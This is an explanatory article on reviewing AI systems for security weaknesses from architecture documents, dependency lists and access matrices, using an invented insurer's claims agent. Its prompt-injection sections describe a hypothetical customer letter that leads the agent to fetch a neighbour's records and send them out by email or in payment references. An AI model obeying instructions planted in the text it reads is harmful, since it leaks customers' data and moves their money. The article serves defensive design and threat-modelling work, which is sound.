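# Finding vulnerabilities and single points of failure in AI systems from architecture documents alone

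## What is a documents-only security review, and what does it work from?

In a documents-only security review, a reviewer looks for weaknesses in a computer system only by reading descriptions of it, without sending it requests, scanning it or trying to break in. The reviewer works mostly from three kinds of document. An architecture document, usually a diagram with notes, describes the system's parts, how they connect and what data passes between them. A dependency list names the software, models, services and suppliers that the system needs to work. An access matrix is a table showing which person, account or program may do what to which resource.

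The reviewer looks for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can use to cause harm, and for single points of failure. A single point of failure is one component, supplier, credential (a password or digital key) or person whose failure alone stops the system or defeats its protection. Security engineers reviewed ordinary software this way long before language models existed. To review an AI system's documents, a reader also needs to know which parts it has that ordinary software lacks.

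### The parts of an AI system

Training data is the text and other material from which a model learns. Training produces weights, a very large set of numbers that determines how the model responds to a given input. Anyone who copies the weights file can run the model. Serving means loading the weights onto computers and using them to answer requests. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, describes these parts through the life of a system. In RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, the design stage covers algorithms, data, staff and computing power, and the development stage covers training and evaluation. The deployment stage centres on the weights, and the operation stage centres on the use of the model inside a company or a product.

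Many companies never handle training data or weights, because they rent a model hosted by a provider and build the software around it. A model gateway is the service that all of an application's requests to language models pass through. Retrieval looks up relevant records and adds them to the model's input. Tools are functions a model uses to act on other systems, for instance by sending an email. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. Accounts are the identities that people and programs use to log in, each with its own permissions.

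An insurer's claims agent, invented here for illustration, reads customers' letters and has three tools, which let it look up claims records, send email and order payments of up to €500 each. The agent calls three services. An identity provider checks which person or program is logging in and confirms that identity to the other systems. A claims database holds the records. A model gateway sends each request to model provider A or model provider B, two outside companies that serve their own models. The insurer holds no training data or model weights.

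### What each kind of document records

The three kinds of document overlap, but each holds information about a part that the other two usually lack.

| Part | Architecture document | Dependency list | Access matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Where the data comes from and which process uses it | Datasets and their suppliers | Who may add or change data |
| Weights | Where the file sits and which servers load it | Model name, version and supplier | Who may copy or replace the file |
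| Serving | Which machines or which provider answer requests | Serving software, hardware, cloud supplier | Who may start, stop or update the service |
| Model gateway | Which programs call it and where it sends requests | Gateway software, model providers | Which programs may call it, who may change its routing |
| Retrieval | Which store the program searches and where the results go | Database and search software | Which records the program may read |
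| Tools | Which outside systems the agent can reach | The service behind each tool | Which actions the agent may take, and up to what limit |
| Accounts | Where login takes place | The identity provider | Every account and its permissions |

For the claims agent, the first three rows are nearly empty. Providers A and B hold the missing information, and the insurer's diagram can show each of them only as a named box. The reviewer should record these gaps. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, publishes assessment procedures for contractors who handle sensitive government information. Under those procedures, an assessor who cannot obtain enough information may mark a requirement "other than satisfied", the same mark that a failed requirement gets.

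American federal agencies gather much of this material into a "system plan". *Developing Security, Privacy, and Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Plans for Systems* (Licata, McWhite and colleagues, 2026) replaced NIST's 2006 guide to such plans. When it announced the draft, NIST said the plans bring together the system's components, its internal and external data flows, the people responsible for managing risk, and the controls (protective measures) "in planned and in place". A reviewer has to separate the planned controls from those in place, because planned controls don't protect the system yet and the two are easy to confuse in a long plan.

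### Examination, interviewing and testing

NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, SP 800-115 (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), distinguishes three methods of security assessment. Testing means exercising part of a system under set conditions and comparing its actual behaviour with the expected behaviour. Examination, which includes reading documents, means inspecting, studying or analysing something to understand it or to obtain evidence. Interviewing means holding discussions with people in the organisation for the same purposes. To assess the claims agent's payment limit, a tester would try to make the agent order a payment of €600 and watch what happened. An examiner would look up the limit in the access matrix, and an interviewer would ask the engineer who built it how it works.

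Scarfone and colleagues say that testing can give a more accurate picture of an organisation's security than examination does, but that it also has drawbacks. Interacting directly with a system may cause it to halt unexpectedly. Tests tend to be narrow because testers have limited time, and organisations avoid techniques that might bring their systems down, while attackers face neither constraint. Scarfone and colleagues conclude that testing is less likely than examination to find weaknesses in policy and configuration, and they recommend combining the two. Radack (2008), in *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, a summary for NIST's readers three months later, repeated the comparison and added that testing may take a good deal of staff time. The comparison is a plausible judgement by experienced practitioners, but neither text includes measurements to support it.

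A documents-only review has only part of the advantage that NIST attributes to examination. In SP 800-115, examination covers configuration files, firewall rules and system logs as well as diagrams and policies. Without the files, rules and logs, a reviewer probably can't find incorrect settings and can mostly find only weaknesses in policy and design.

Scarfone and colleagues treat this narrower activity separately and call it documentation review. The assessor checks whether security policies, architectures, operating procedures, agreements between connected systems and incident response plans are current and complete. Typical findings are procedures for protocols that are no longer used, or a new operating system that the documents leave out. Such gaps can lead staff to omit a control or set it up wrongly. The review establishes that the instructions exist, but Scarfone and colleagues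 state that it "does not ensure that security controls are implemented properly". The results can also improve later tests. For example, if a policy sets a minimum password length, a tester can configure password-cracking software to match.

NIST has not replaced SP 800-115, which is now eighteen years old, and its *News & Updates* list no revision among the announcements of summer and autumn 2026. NIST's newer texts keep the same scheme and make the limit easier to see. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) uses the methods "examine", "interview" and "test". It classes architectures and design documents as "specifications" and reserves testing for mechanisms (the working safeguards) and activities (the things people do to protect the system), so an assessor can examine a diagram but cannot test it.

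Ross and Pillitteri give an example procedure for privileged accounts, the ones with administrator powers. The assessor must determine whether the organisation has defined which people or roles may hold such accounts, and whether it has restricted the accounts to them. A policy document can settle only the first point, since a rule may exist that nobody enforces. To settle the second, the assessor needs other items from their list, such as system-generated account lists, configuration settings and audit records, or a test of the mechanism itself. Ross and Pillitteri took their procedures from a larger NIST catalogue, SP 800-53A. When NIST (2022) released the catalogue's current revision, it gave the purpose as verifying that controls are implemented and achieve the desired outcomes. The procedures for enhanced security requirements that NIST (2026) released in May come from the same catalogue.

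### Design flaws and implementation bugs

This limit exists because systems go wrong in two ways. A design flaw is a weakness in a system's plan that remains even if engineers carry out the plan perfectly. An implementation bug is a mistake in carrying out the plan, in code or configuration.

The insurer's payment limit could have either problem. Suppose the plan caps each payment at €500 but sets no daily total. An attacker who gains control of the agent can order a hundred payments of €500 and take €50,000, even though every check works as designed. This is a design flaw, which a reviewer can find by noticing that the only limit in the access matrix applies to single payments.

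Now suppose the plan does include a daily total, but the code has a fault. The programmer applied the €500 check to the first attempt at a payment but forgot to apply it to retries after a network error. If an order for €5,000 hits a network error, it goes through on the second try because the software doesn't check it again. This is an implementation bug. The insurer's documents would look the same with or without it, so reading them cannot reveal it.

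If a dependency list includes a program version with a published bug, a reviewer has good reason to look further. The reviewer won't find a similar clue to a zero-day vulnerability, which is still unknown to the people who could fix it.

### When documents are all a reviewer has

Given these limits, one might ask why anyone would settle for documents. Often the reviewer has no choice.

Before a system is built, there is nothing to test, but design flaws are easiest to remove. The insurer, for example, can add a daily total to the plan without rewriting any software. A review at this stage can cover a good deal. RAND's table of controls lists identity and access control, the origin of data and the security of suppliers from the design stage onwards. It lists monitoring of the running system only from deployment, so before then a reviewer can at most check that monitoring is planned.

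A supplier's system, by contrast, exists but belongs to someone else. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break in, and the insurer can authorise one only on its own machines. If provider A's terms forbid testing, the insurer has to work from what provider A will hand over. A supplier may also prepare its documents once, to win the contract, and then not update them. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm writing about the new NIST guidance on system plans, suggests that contracts could require suppliers to keep their architecture diagrams and data-flow documents current. Buyers would then have better documents to read, but still no way to check them.

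In other cases the owner could permit a test but decides that the risk is too great. A hospital or a power company may not accept even a small chance of the sudden halts that Scarfone and colleagues describe. Testing an agent carries a further risk because the agent can act. A successful test of the insurer's live system might email a real customer or move real money. Scarfone and colleagues recommend running tests outside working hours or on a duplicate of the system. A duplicate is sensible where one exists, but its accounts and settings may differ from the original's, and then the results only partly apply to the original.

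Finally, some readers are outside the organisation. A company considering buying the claims agent, or a regulator who receives a file about it, may have no login and no right to demand one. They are in a weaker position than an internal reviewer with the same papers, who can at least ask an engineer whether a connection on the diagram was ever built.

### The intended system and the running system

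A documents-only review covers less than everything one can read without attacking a system. NIST's glossary entry *Review Techniques* describes something close to that broader category. It groups reading documents with reading logs, firewall rules and configuration files, and even with listening to network traffic, and calls them all "passive". This grouping is right about risk, since none of these techniques involves breaking in.

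Architecture documents describe the system that somebody intended to build, which may differ from the running system recorded in configuration files and logs. If the insurer's diagram shows a gateway that can use provider A or provider B, a reader will conclude that the agent can survive the loss of either one. But an engineer may have since removed provider B from the gateway's configuration, and the logs may show no requests to B after that. In that case, the diagram still matches the plan, but the reader's conclusion about the running system is wrong.

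NIST builds its automated assessments on this same difference. The software compares a system's desired state with its actual state and reports a defect where the two differ (NIST, 2016). Architecture documents can supply only the desired state, and obtaining the actual state requires access to the machines. Scarfone and colleagues note that viewing some security settings requires administrator privileges, and they want only trained administrators to retrieve configuration files, so that a visitor doesn't accidentally change or delete a setting. An outside buyer will seldom get this access, so in practice the boundary also separates people with access from those without it.

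A dependency list or access matrix can describe either the planned system or the running one. If an architect typed the insurer's access matrix into a spreadsheet while planning the system, it is evidence of what the architect wanted. If an administrator exported it from the identity provider last week, it is evidence of what the accounts could do that day. The two tables can look identical. A dependency list may also be written from memory or generated from the installed software. A reviewer should therefore ask who or what produced each table, and when, because documents tend to become inaccurate as engineers make changes that nobody writes down.

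## How do reviewers find design weaknesses in an architecture diagram?

Reviewers mostly use threat modelling, which means working from a description of a system to list systematically what could go wrong with it. *Threat modeling* (Yskout, Heyman et al., 2020) organises the work around four questions from the security engineer Adam Shostack: what the team is building, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the team did a good enough job. An architecture diagram answers only the first. Reviewers need a method to answer the second, because if they just look at the diagram, they will find only the problems that happen to come to mind.

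Microsoft has had written threat modeling methods since 1999, and its early sessions relied on brainstorming. Shostack (2008) reports in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* that brainstorming left gaps and was hard to repeat, even with experts. Telling engineers to "think like an attacker" didn't help much because many didn't know how. Microsoft's trainers found that people did much better with some structure, and they used Microsoft's *STRIDE chart* (2007) as one of their teaching aids.

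Reviewers using the structured method follow a fixed order. They draw the system, mark where trust changes, write down assumptions, match each part of the drawing to the kinds of threat that usually affect it, work through the matches and record the results.

### Drawing the system

Reviewers work from a data-flow diagram, which shows a system's processes, data stores, outside parties and the data that moves between them. *Threat Modeling*, an article for Microsoft's developers by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, uses a circle for a process (running code), two parallel lines for a data store, a rectangle for an outside party and an arrow for a data flow. A dotted line marks a trust boundary, where data or control passes between parties that are trusted to different degrees. Microsoft chose these diagrams because they are easy to understand and because many attacks on software travel with the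 data.

In the insurer's diagram, the customer, the bank and model providers A and B are outside parties. The claims agent, the model gateway and the identity provider are processes, and the claims database is a data store. The arrows show letters coming in, records moving from the database to the agent, prompts passing through the gateway to a provider, and emails and payment orders going out. Trust boundaries separate the customer from the agent, the gateway from the two providers, and the insurer from its bank.

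A reviewer can find mistakes in such a drawing before thinking about any attack. Hernan and colleagues give the example of a system that collects and analyses sales files. Their first diagram showed data going into the analysis database but nobody reading it. The customer hadn't mentioned any readers, but somebody was going to have access. The insurer's architect could easily make the same mistake by drawing the agent's connection to the claims database and forgetting the claims handlers who also read and edit the records. Hernan and colleagues also check for data that goes straight from a person to a disk. A program has to write that data, so a diagram that shows no process there has usually left out part of the system.

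Hernan and colleagues also redrew the salespeople's laptops as outside parties, without showing the software on them, because an attacker doesn't have to use that software. Similarly, if the insurer's website strips odd formatting from letters before sending them on, the stripping must happen on the insurer's server to protect the agent, because an attacker can skip a step that runs in the customer's browser.

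Trust boundaries are the most subjective part of the diagram, as Hernan and colleagues admit. Two competent reviewers may place them differently, and the placement affects how closely they examine each arrow.

### From elements to threats

STRIDE is an acronym for six categories of threat. Threats in each category violate a property that a secure system should have, and tend to affect only certain kinds of element. The table combines the definitions with Hernan and colleagues' mapping of categories to elements.

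| Category | What the attacker does | Property it breaks | Outside party | Process | Data store | Data flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretends to be another person or program | Authentication | Yes | Yes | | |
| Tampering | Changes data or code without permission | Integrity | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repudiation | Takes an action and plausibly denies it | Non-repudiation | Yes | Yes | Logs only | |
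| Information disclosure | Obtains data meant for others | Confidentiality | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Denial of service | Makes something unavailable to its users | Availability | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains rights that they should not have | Authorisation | | Yes | | |

The entry for logs comes from Shostack, who notes that an attacker may delete a log to hide what happened. He says the mapping comes from an unpublished analysis of past vulnerabilities, and he does not claim that it applies everywhere. The mapping covers the kinds of problem for which Microsoft issues updates, and he expects other organisations to extend or replace it. So the table summarises how conventional software had failed by 2008.

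The arrow that carries a customer's letter to the agent is a data flow, so the reviewer considers three categories of threat. Someone could change the bank account in the letter on its way (tampering), read the medical details in it (information disclosure), or send so many letters that genuine ones wait for weeks (denial of service). The reviewer checks whether the documents mention encryption for this connection and a limit on how many letters one sender may submit.

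The reviewer checks the claims database, a data store, for the same three threats. For tampering, the reviewer asks who can write to it. The agent's tool only looks up records, so any arrow from the agent back into the database should be explained. For information disclosure, the reviewer asks whether the agent can open every record or only those of the customer whose letter it is handling. For denial of service, the reviewer considers that an agent repeating the same search could slow the database down for the claims handlers.

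The agent is a process, so all six categories apply. Another program could impersonate the agent to the payment system (spoofing). An employee could edit the standing instructions that the agent receives with every letter (tampering). After a disputed payment, the log might show only that "the claims agent" ordered it, so nobody could prove whether a letter, an engineer or the model caused the payment (repudiation). The agent could put one customer's details in an email to another customer (information disclosure). An enormous attachment could keep the agent busy for hours (denial of service). A customer, who has no right to order payments, could get the agent to order one (elevation of privilege).

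A reviewer can get from a threat category to a concrete attack by using a threat tree, a branching checklist of ways the threat could happen. Shostack (2014), in *Threat Trees*, arranges the trees by type of element, so a reviewer looking at a data store can go straight to the tree for tampering with data stores. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had students apply STRIDE to a newspaper publisher's system. They concluded that the technique is not hard to learn but takes a lot of time, and that analysts overlook many threats.

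Finally, the reviewer records each threat with a response. Shostack lists the possible responses in order of preference: redesign the system, use a standard protection, build a custom protection (with caution), or accept the risk under the organisation's rules. He also recommends entering threats in the bug tracker, because developers know what to do with a bug. In a documents-only review, the reviewer should also record whether the documents address the threat, contradict each other about it, or don't mention it.

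The result is a list of problems in individual components, and it can look more complete than it is. Hernan and colleagues say they cannot prove a system secure this way, because components that are safe separately may be unsafe when connected. They add that many threats appear only when designers join systems. This applies to an agent, whose purpose is to connect a mailbox, a database and a payment system.

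### What a wrong assumption hides

According to Shostack, a typical diagram has between 10 and 150 elements. With two to six threat categories to consider for each element, a reviewer of a 150-element diagram has at least 300 element-category pairs to check. No one investigates them all with equal care. Reviewers reduce the number by making assumptions about the system, and the best evidence on how they do this is *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021).

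Van Landuyt and Joosen collected 96 threat models of the same online service, which produces and delivers documents such as payslips and invoices. Master's students made 91 of the models and security experts made five. The researchers sorted the 640 assumptions recorded in the models by purpose and found that 59% served to exclude threats from the analysis. The share was higher among the experts' assumptions, 28 out of 38, but five experts are too few for a firm comparison.

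One participant assumed that all data flows inside the system stayed within a local network, "so we don't consider them to be tampered with". This assumption excludes tampering for every internal arrow on the diagram. In the insurer's system, one of those arrows is the gateway's reply to the agent, which contains the model's choice of what to do next. An attacker who can alter that reply can tell the agent to order a payment, without touching the agent or the model. If the insurer later moves the gateway to a cloud service, the assumption becomes false and the tampering threats apply again, but the list of findings still won't include them.

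Van Landuyt and Joosen judged 39 of the students' 602 assumptions (6.5%) implausible, and these came from 23 of the 91 students. They also judged one of the experts' 38 assumptions implausible. In one case, a participant assumed that delivery reports contained nothing useful to an attacker, although the reports revealed who had received and read a document. These figures don't measure how many real threats the bad assumptions hid, and the students worked for only two and a half hours and left out two of the six STRIDE categories. Whatever the exact rate, a wrong assumption can do more harm than a single overlooked threat, because it can lead the reviewer to miss a dozen threats.

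About 70% of the assumptions didn't state what followed from them. A typical one is "Passwords are encrypted", which doesn't let a later reader tell which threats the writer excluded because of it. Fixing this takes little work. Van Landuyt and Joosen want reviewers to record both the condition and its consequence, so that someone can find and reopen the excluded threats if the condition fails. They also describe a template by Shostack with spaces for the impact if the assumption is wrong, the person to ask and the person following it up. For the insurer, an entry might read: "We assume that only the gateway can send replies to the agent, so we left out tampering on that arrow. If this is wrong, an attacker can order payments. Ask the network team."

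Van Landuyt and Joosen argue against using data-flow diagrams as the only basis for threat modelling. Many participants in their study assumed details that the diagram had no symbol for, such as which machines run a process or what protections already exist. This gives reviewers a reason to ask for the deployment plan and the access matrix as well as the diagram.

### Adapting the method to AI

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a small American research group, applied this kind of review to a generic machine-learning system (BIML, 2020). According to Dark Reading's *Architectural Analysis IDs 78 Specific Risks in Machine-Learning Systems*, the researchers divided the system into nine components: raw data, dataset assembly, datasets, learning algorithms, evaluation, inputs, the trained model, the inference algorithm (which uses the model to produce answers) and outputs. They then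 listed the risks in each component, 78 in total.

In January 2024 BIML repeated the exercise for large language models and identified 81 risks, including ten it considered the most important. Gary McGraw, who co-founded the institute, attributes 23 of the 81 (28%) to the "black box" model, whose internals only the company that built it can see. Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape Risks* (2024) likewise reports that more than a quarter of the risks stem from a lack of visibility.

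For the insurer, these 23 risks are internal to providers A and B, so the reviewer should record them as questions for the two companies. BIML presents its lists as a baseline for examining a specific system, so a reviewer who has copied out all 81 risks still has to examine the insurer's system against them.

In asset-centred methods, reviewers start from what is worth protecting, rather than from the diagram as in STRIDE, and work out how each item could fail. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes two of these methods. In STRIDE-AI, by Mauri and Damiani, reviewers list the assets at each stage from data collection to deployment, define how each can fail and work out threats from those failures. ThreatFinderAI, by von der Assen and colleagues, adds prompts and pre-trained models to the data-flow diagram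 as separate items and includes software that suggests threats to them.

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* gives similar advice. Its list of assets includes the integrity of instructions, prompts and an agent's actions, alongside private data. This list is useful because the insurer's diagram may omit the agent's standing instructions. These are a few paragraphs of text in a file, which an architect may not think of as a data store. But anyone who can edit the file can change how the agent handles every letter. An asset-centred reviewer would add the file to the diagram and ask who may write to it.

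Microsoft also warns that threat modelling works only when it covers the system as it operates, "not the simplified version of design docs". A reviewer who has only documents can't fully meet that condition, but can reject a diagram that doesn't show how the system assembles a prompt, which texts go into it and where each one comes from.

Reviewers can next use two public catalogues to name the attacks. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains ATLAS, a knowledge base of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. MITRE keeps revising it, so a review should state which version the reviewer used. OWASP, a volunteer organisation for software security, publishes a Top 10 of risks for applications built on language models. The 2025 edition ranks prompt injection first, in which text placed in a model's input makes the model follow an attacker's instructions.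 The other risks are sensitive information disclosure, supply chain weaknesses, data and model poisoning, improper output handling, excessive agency (a model can do more than its task requires), leakage of the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), weaknesses in the stores used for retrieval, misinformation, and unbounded consumption of computing resources. In December 2025 OWASP added a separate Top 10 for agents, which includes hijacking an agent's goals and misusing its tools.

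Neither catalogue locates anything. A reviewer may know that "excessive agency" exists and still not see it on a particular diagram.

### A trial with a system that reads email

In July 2026 Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues reported applying three AI-aware methods to one real system. They chose the methods from eight suitable papers, which they had selected by screening 337 literature search results. The methods were ThreatFinderAI; the AI-as-a-Service framework, which lists STRIDE threats for groups of AI assets; and ADMIn, which organises attacks by whether they target the dataset, the model or the input.

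The system belonged to a small or medium-sized company and resembled the insurer's. It read customers' emails and PDF attachments and produced market reports for them, partly using language models. Its diagram had 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 outside parties. The researchers analysed the parts that used language models and compared their findings with the 2025 OWASP list. One category, on the stores used for retrieval, didn't apply.

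All three methods identified threats of data disclosure, poisoning and excessive consumption. ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI also identified prompt injection, but the AI-as-a-Service framework did not. Each method therefore covered three or four of the nine applicable categories. The researchers could not match any findings to the other five, which were supply chain, improper output handling, excessive agency, system prompt leakage and misinformation.

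These results come from one system, and the researchers matched findings to categories conservatively, so some of the gaps may reflect their caution. An experienced reviewer would probably also have noticed weaknesses that the methods didn't prompt them to look for. The gap in excessive agency is still concerning, because in a system that can send email or pay money, the model's permissions matter at least as much as the input an attacker can give it.

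Seven members of the company's development team then read a report on the results and rated each method. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on every measure, which the researchers connect with its software support and detailed catalogue. All three methods scored lowest on finding threats that involve people, such as staff who trust the model's output too readily. One developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said the team wouldn't have caught data leakage through cloud services on its own. The developers wanted checklists or templates, a short training session and a link to their existing task tracker before they would use such methods regularly.

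The developers judged a written summary and hadn't used the methods, so their ratings are first impressions. The comment about prompt injection, from someone on a team whose product opens attachments from outside the company, is still worth a reviewer's attention. If the people who draw the diagram haven't considered that an attachment can contain instructions, they won't mark attachments as a danger, and the reviewer will have to.

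### Prompt injection as a design flaw

Ordinary software keeps instructions and data apart, so a database program can store a letter containing the words "delete all records" without acting on them. A language model receives its instructions and the letter as one stream of text and, as Microsoft puts it, can interpret hostile text as executable intent. Engineers can reduce how often this happens, but they have no faulty line of code to correct.

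nccdavid (2024), in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, written for the security company NCC Group, draws a blunt conclusion from this. Designers should treat the language model itself as a possible attacker and deny it access to anything that they wouldn't give an attacker, above all when it handles untrusted data. His example is a common layout in which users reach a company's data through an interface that checks their rights, and a language model reaches the same data through a more generous one. An attacker whom the first interface blocks can simply persuade the model to fetch the data. He regards filters and "watchdog" models that look for suspicious text as useful extra layers, but inadequate as the main defence.

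To apply this advice to a diagram, the reviewer assumes that a prompt injection in some letter will fool provider A's model, and uses the model's connections to work out what the model could then do. They don't need to know whether a given letter would succeed.

In the insurer's case, suppose a customer's letter contains instructions for the agent to look up a named neighbour's claims and email them to an address at the bottom of the page. The agent puts the letter into a prompt and sends it through the gateway to provider A. The model returns a request to use the lookup tool. The claims database confirms that the agent's account may read claims and returns the neighbour's records. The model then returns a request to send the email, which the agent is also allowed to do. The identity provider, the database and the email service have all run their intended checks. The records leak even though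 nobody broke in and the insurer's engineers built the system as planned.

The flaw is therefore in the design itself, because one agent reads untrusted text, can reach private data and can send data outward. Removing any one of these abilities prevents this particular theft. If the agent doesn't read the letters, the attacker can't give it instructions. If it can't reach the records, or has no email or other outlet, it can't send them to the attacker.

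In June 2025, Simon Willison, a British programmer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, gave the name "lethal trifecta" to the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The rule concerns data theft, and a reviewer can apply it to a diagram in minutes, but it is easy to overlook a way for data to leave the system. For example, if the insurer removes the agent's email tool, the agent can still send data out by ordering a payment, because payments usually carry a short reference text that the recipient can read.

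Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, extends Willison's idea. Within one session, an agent should be able to do no more than two of three things: process untrustworthy inputs, access sensitive systems or private data, and change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three shouldn't act without supervision, such as a person's approval. Because the rule includes changes as well as messages, it covers the payments directly. A letter that makes the agent pay €500 to a stranger is a breach even if no private data leaves the company.

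An agent with only two abilities isn't always safe either. If the agent could read letters and order payments but couldn't open the claims database, a reviewer might count two abilities and pass it, although an attacker could still make it send money. Willison objected in November 2025 that untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm without any private data. The insurer's payment system may already count as a "sensitive system" under Meta's rule, depending on interpretation, and a careful reviewer would treat it as one.

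*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) limits what can happen after an agent reads untrusted text, rather than counting the agent's abilities. Once the agent has read the text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with consequences. The paper describes six patterns that achieve this. In one, the model only picks an action from a fixed list and never sees the results. In another, the agent settles its full plan before it reads anything untrusted, so a hostile document can affect the content of a step but can't add a new one. A third pattern uses two models, one that has tools but never sees untrusted text and another that reads the text but has no tools.

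A reviewer can use Willison's and Meta's rules to notice a problem in a diagram, then use the design patterns to suggest what to draw instead.

### Redesigning the claims agent

The two-model pattern fits the insurer well. A new component, the reader, receives the letters. It uses a language model but has no tools, no account on the claims database and no way to send email. Its only output is a form with fixed fields: a policy number, a claim number, the date of the loss, the amount claimed in euros and a type of claim chosen from a list. An ordinary program with no language model then checks the form and rejects a claim number in the wrong format, an impossible date or a type that isn't on the list. The agent receives the checked form instead of the letter.

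The letter about the neighbour's claims may well still take over the reader, but the attack now fails because the reader can't look anything up and the form has no field for "send the records to this address". On the redrawn diagram, the trust boundary runs between the reader and the checking program. Under either Willison's or Meta's rule, the reader has one of the three abilities and the agent has two.

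Even after the redesign, a hijacked reader can fill in the form falsely, for instance with someone else's claim number. So the checking program has to confirm that the claim belongs to the person who sent the letter. The agent should send payments only to the bank account on file and emails only to the address on file. Someone can still claim €500 for a loss that never happened, but that is ordinary insurance fraud, which the company faced before it had an agent. The payment limit also still needs a daily total.

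Two details could undo the arrangement, and a reviewer can spot both in the documents. First, someone may add a free-text "notes" field to the form because claims handlers find it helpful. That field can carry instructions, so the agent would again be reading the attacker's words. Second, and less obviously, if the claims database includes descriptions that staff copied from earlier letters, the agent reads customers' text every time it opens a record. An attacker could send a letter in March that takes effect in June, when the agent handles a later claim. A reviewer who assumes the database is safe because it is internal would miss this. The reviewer should follow customers' text along every arrow, into and out of each store, and the agent should get only the fixed fields of a record.

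### Do the rules flag too much?

A common objection to these rules is that most useful agents fail them, so an owner learns little from a reported failure. An office assistant reads incoming mail, searches private files and sends replies. A programming assistant reads web pages, opens a company's source code and runs commands. Both have all three abilities because they need them to be useful.

The objection is right that the rules don't rank weaknesses by severity. An agent that can reveal a lunch menu fails Willison's test just as one that can reveal medical records does. But the warnings are still real, because in each case an attacker's text has a path to private data, and that path is no safer because many products have it. The reviewer has to judge the severity. Microsoft suggests setting priorities by impact, since a failure that occurs once in a million interactions may happen thousands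 of times a day in a widely used system. Likelihood then helps to decide the response, such as whether staff can handle failures by hand or need automatic controls.

Owners who want to keep all three abilities usually propose human approval, which Meta's rule allows and Microsoft recommends for high-risk or irreversible actions. Its value depends on what the person sees. If an insurance clerk approves payments from the agent's summary, a hostile letter may have shaped the summary too. The clerk needs to see the original letter and the payment order side by side, with enough time to read them. If a diagram shows only a box labelled "human approval", reviewers can't tell what the clerk will see or how much time the clerk will have.

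Redesign also makes unusual cases harder to handle. A customer's three-page explanation of an unusual situation won't fit into five fields, so someone at the insurer will have to read the letter. A claims department can tolerate this because most of its work follows a form anyway. A general office assistant has no such form, since its owner wants it to handle whatever arrives. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on the current kind of language model, and they aim their patterns at agents with a specific job.

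So the objection is reasonable for general assistants, whose owners may have to accept some risk and keep the most damaging data and actions out of the assistant's reach. It is weak for an agent like the insurer's, because the job is narrow, a form can handle nearly all of it, and without the form a single letter could expose any claims record the agent's account can open.

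## What does an access matrix reveal?

An access matrix shows what the agent's account can open and spend, and so how much damage a hijacked agent could do. It also covers people and programs that never see a customer's letter. The most serious weakness it shows at the insurer involves an engineer who has no right to order payments. Changing how the agent reads letters doesn't remove that weakness.

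### Subjects, objects and rights

*Protection* (Lampson, 1971) described the matrix as a general model of who can use what in a computer. It has a row for each "domain", a context in which a program runs with certain powers, and a column for each object that needs protection, such as a file. Each cell lists the access that domain has to that object, such as "read" or "write".

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) gave the model the notation that later researchers adopted. *S* is the set of subjects (the people, accounts or programs that act), *O* is the set of objects and *R* is the set of rights. The cell *P*[*s*, *o*] holds the rights that subject *s* has over object *o*, so *P*[*s*, *o*] ⊆ *R*. Every subject is also an object, because one account can have rights over another, such as the right to reset its password.

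Lampson also gave rules for changing the cells. A domain with "owner" access to an object can give any other domain rights over it. A domain with "control" access to another domain can take rights away from it. A domain can also pass on any right that carries a "copy flag". Lampson added the flag because otherwise nobody could stop a half-tested program from giving away access to everything it could use. A spreadsheet of permissions may well leave out who can change those permissions, so a reviewer should ask about that too.

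Most cells in the matrix are empty, so Lampson considered it impractical to store the whole table. Systems instead store a list of rights for each domain or a list of permitted users for each object. The insurer probably has both, with the identity provider listing rights by account and the payment service listing its own users. Whoever assembles the matrix from these lists will leave out a whole column if they forget a service.

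Here is part of the insurer's matrix, without the email service and the model gateway. The build pipeline is a program that takes code from the repository, turns it into a working version of the agent service and deploys (installs and starts) it.

| | Code repository | Agent service | Claims database | Payment service | Audit log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | | | Read | Order payments | |
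| ML engineer | Write | | | | |
| Build pipeline | Read | Deploy | | | Delete |
| Agent account | | | Read | Order payments up to €500 each | Add entries |

The reviewer also needs to know from the architecture document that the agent service runs under the agent account. Any code in the service can therefore use that account's rights.

### Checking rows and columns

A reviewer can look for excess rights by naming, for each filled cell, a task that needs the right. The build pipeline needs to read the repository and deploy the service, but it has no obvious reason to delete the audit log, which records what the agent did. Someone may have granted that right so the pipeline could clear test entries, and then never revoked it. The agent account's right to read the claims database is harder to judge, because the cell doesn't show whether "read" covers every record or only the current customer's.

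To find shared accounts, the reviewer compares the rows with a list of staff. "Clerk" might be a role, with a separate login for each clerk, or one login that eight people use. In Lampson's model, the system attaches the sender's identity to each message, so the sender can't forge it. But if eight clerks share a login, the payment service receives the same genuine identity from all of them, and the insurer can't tell which one ordered a payment.

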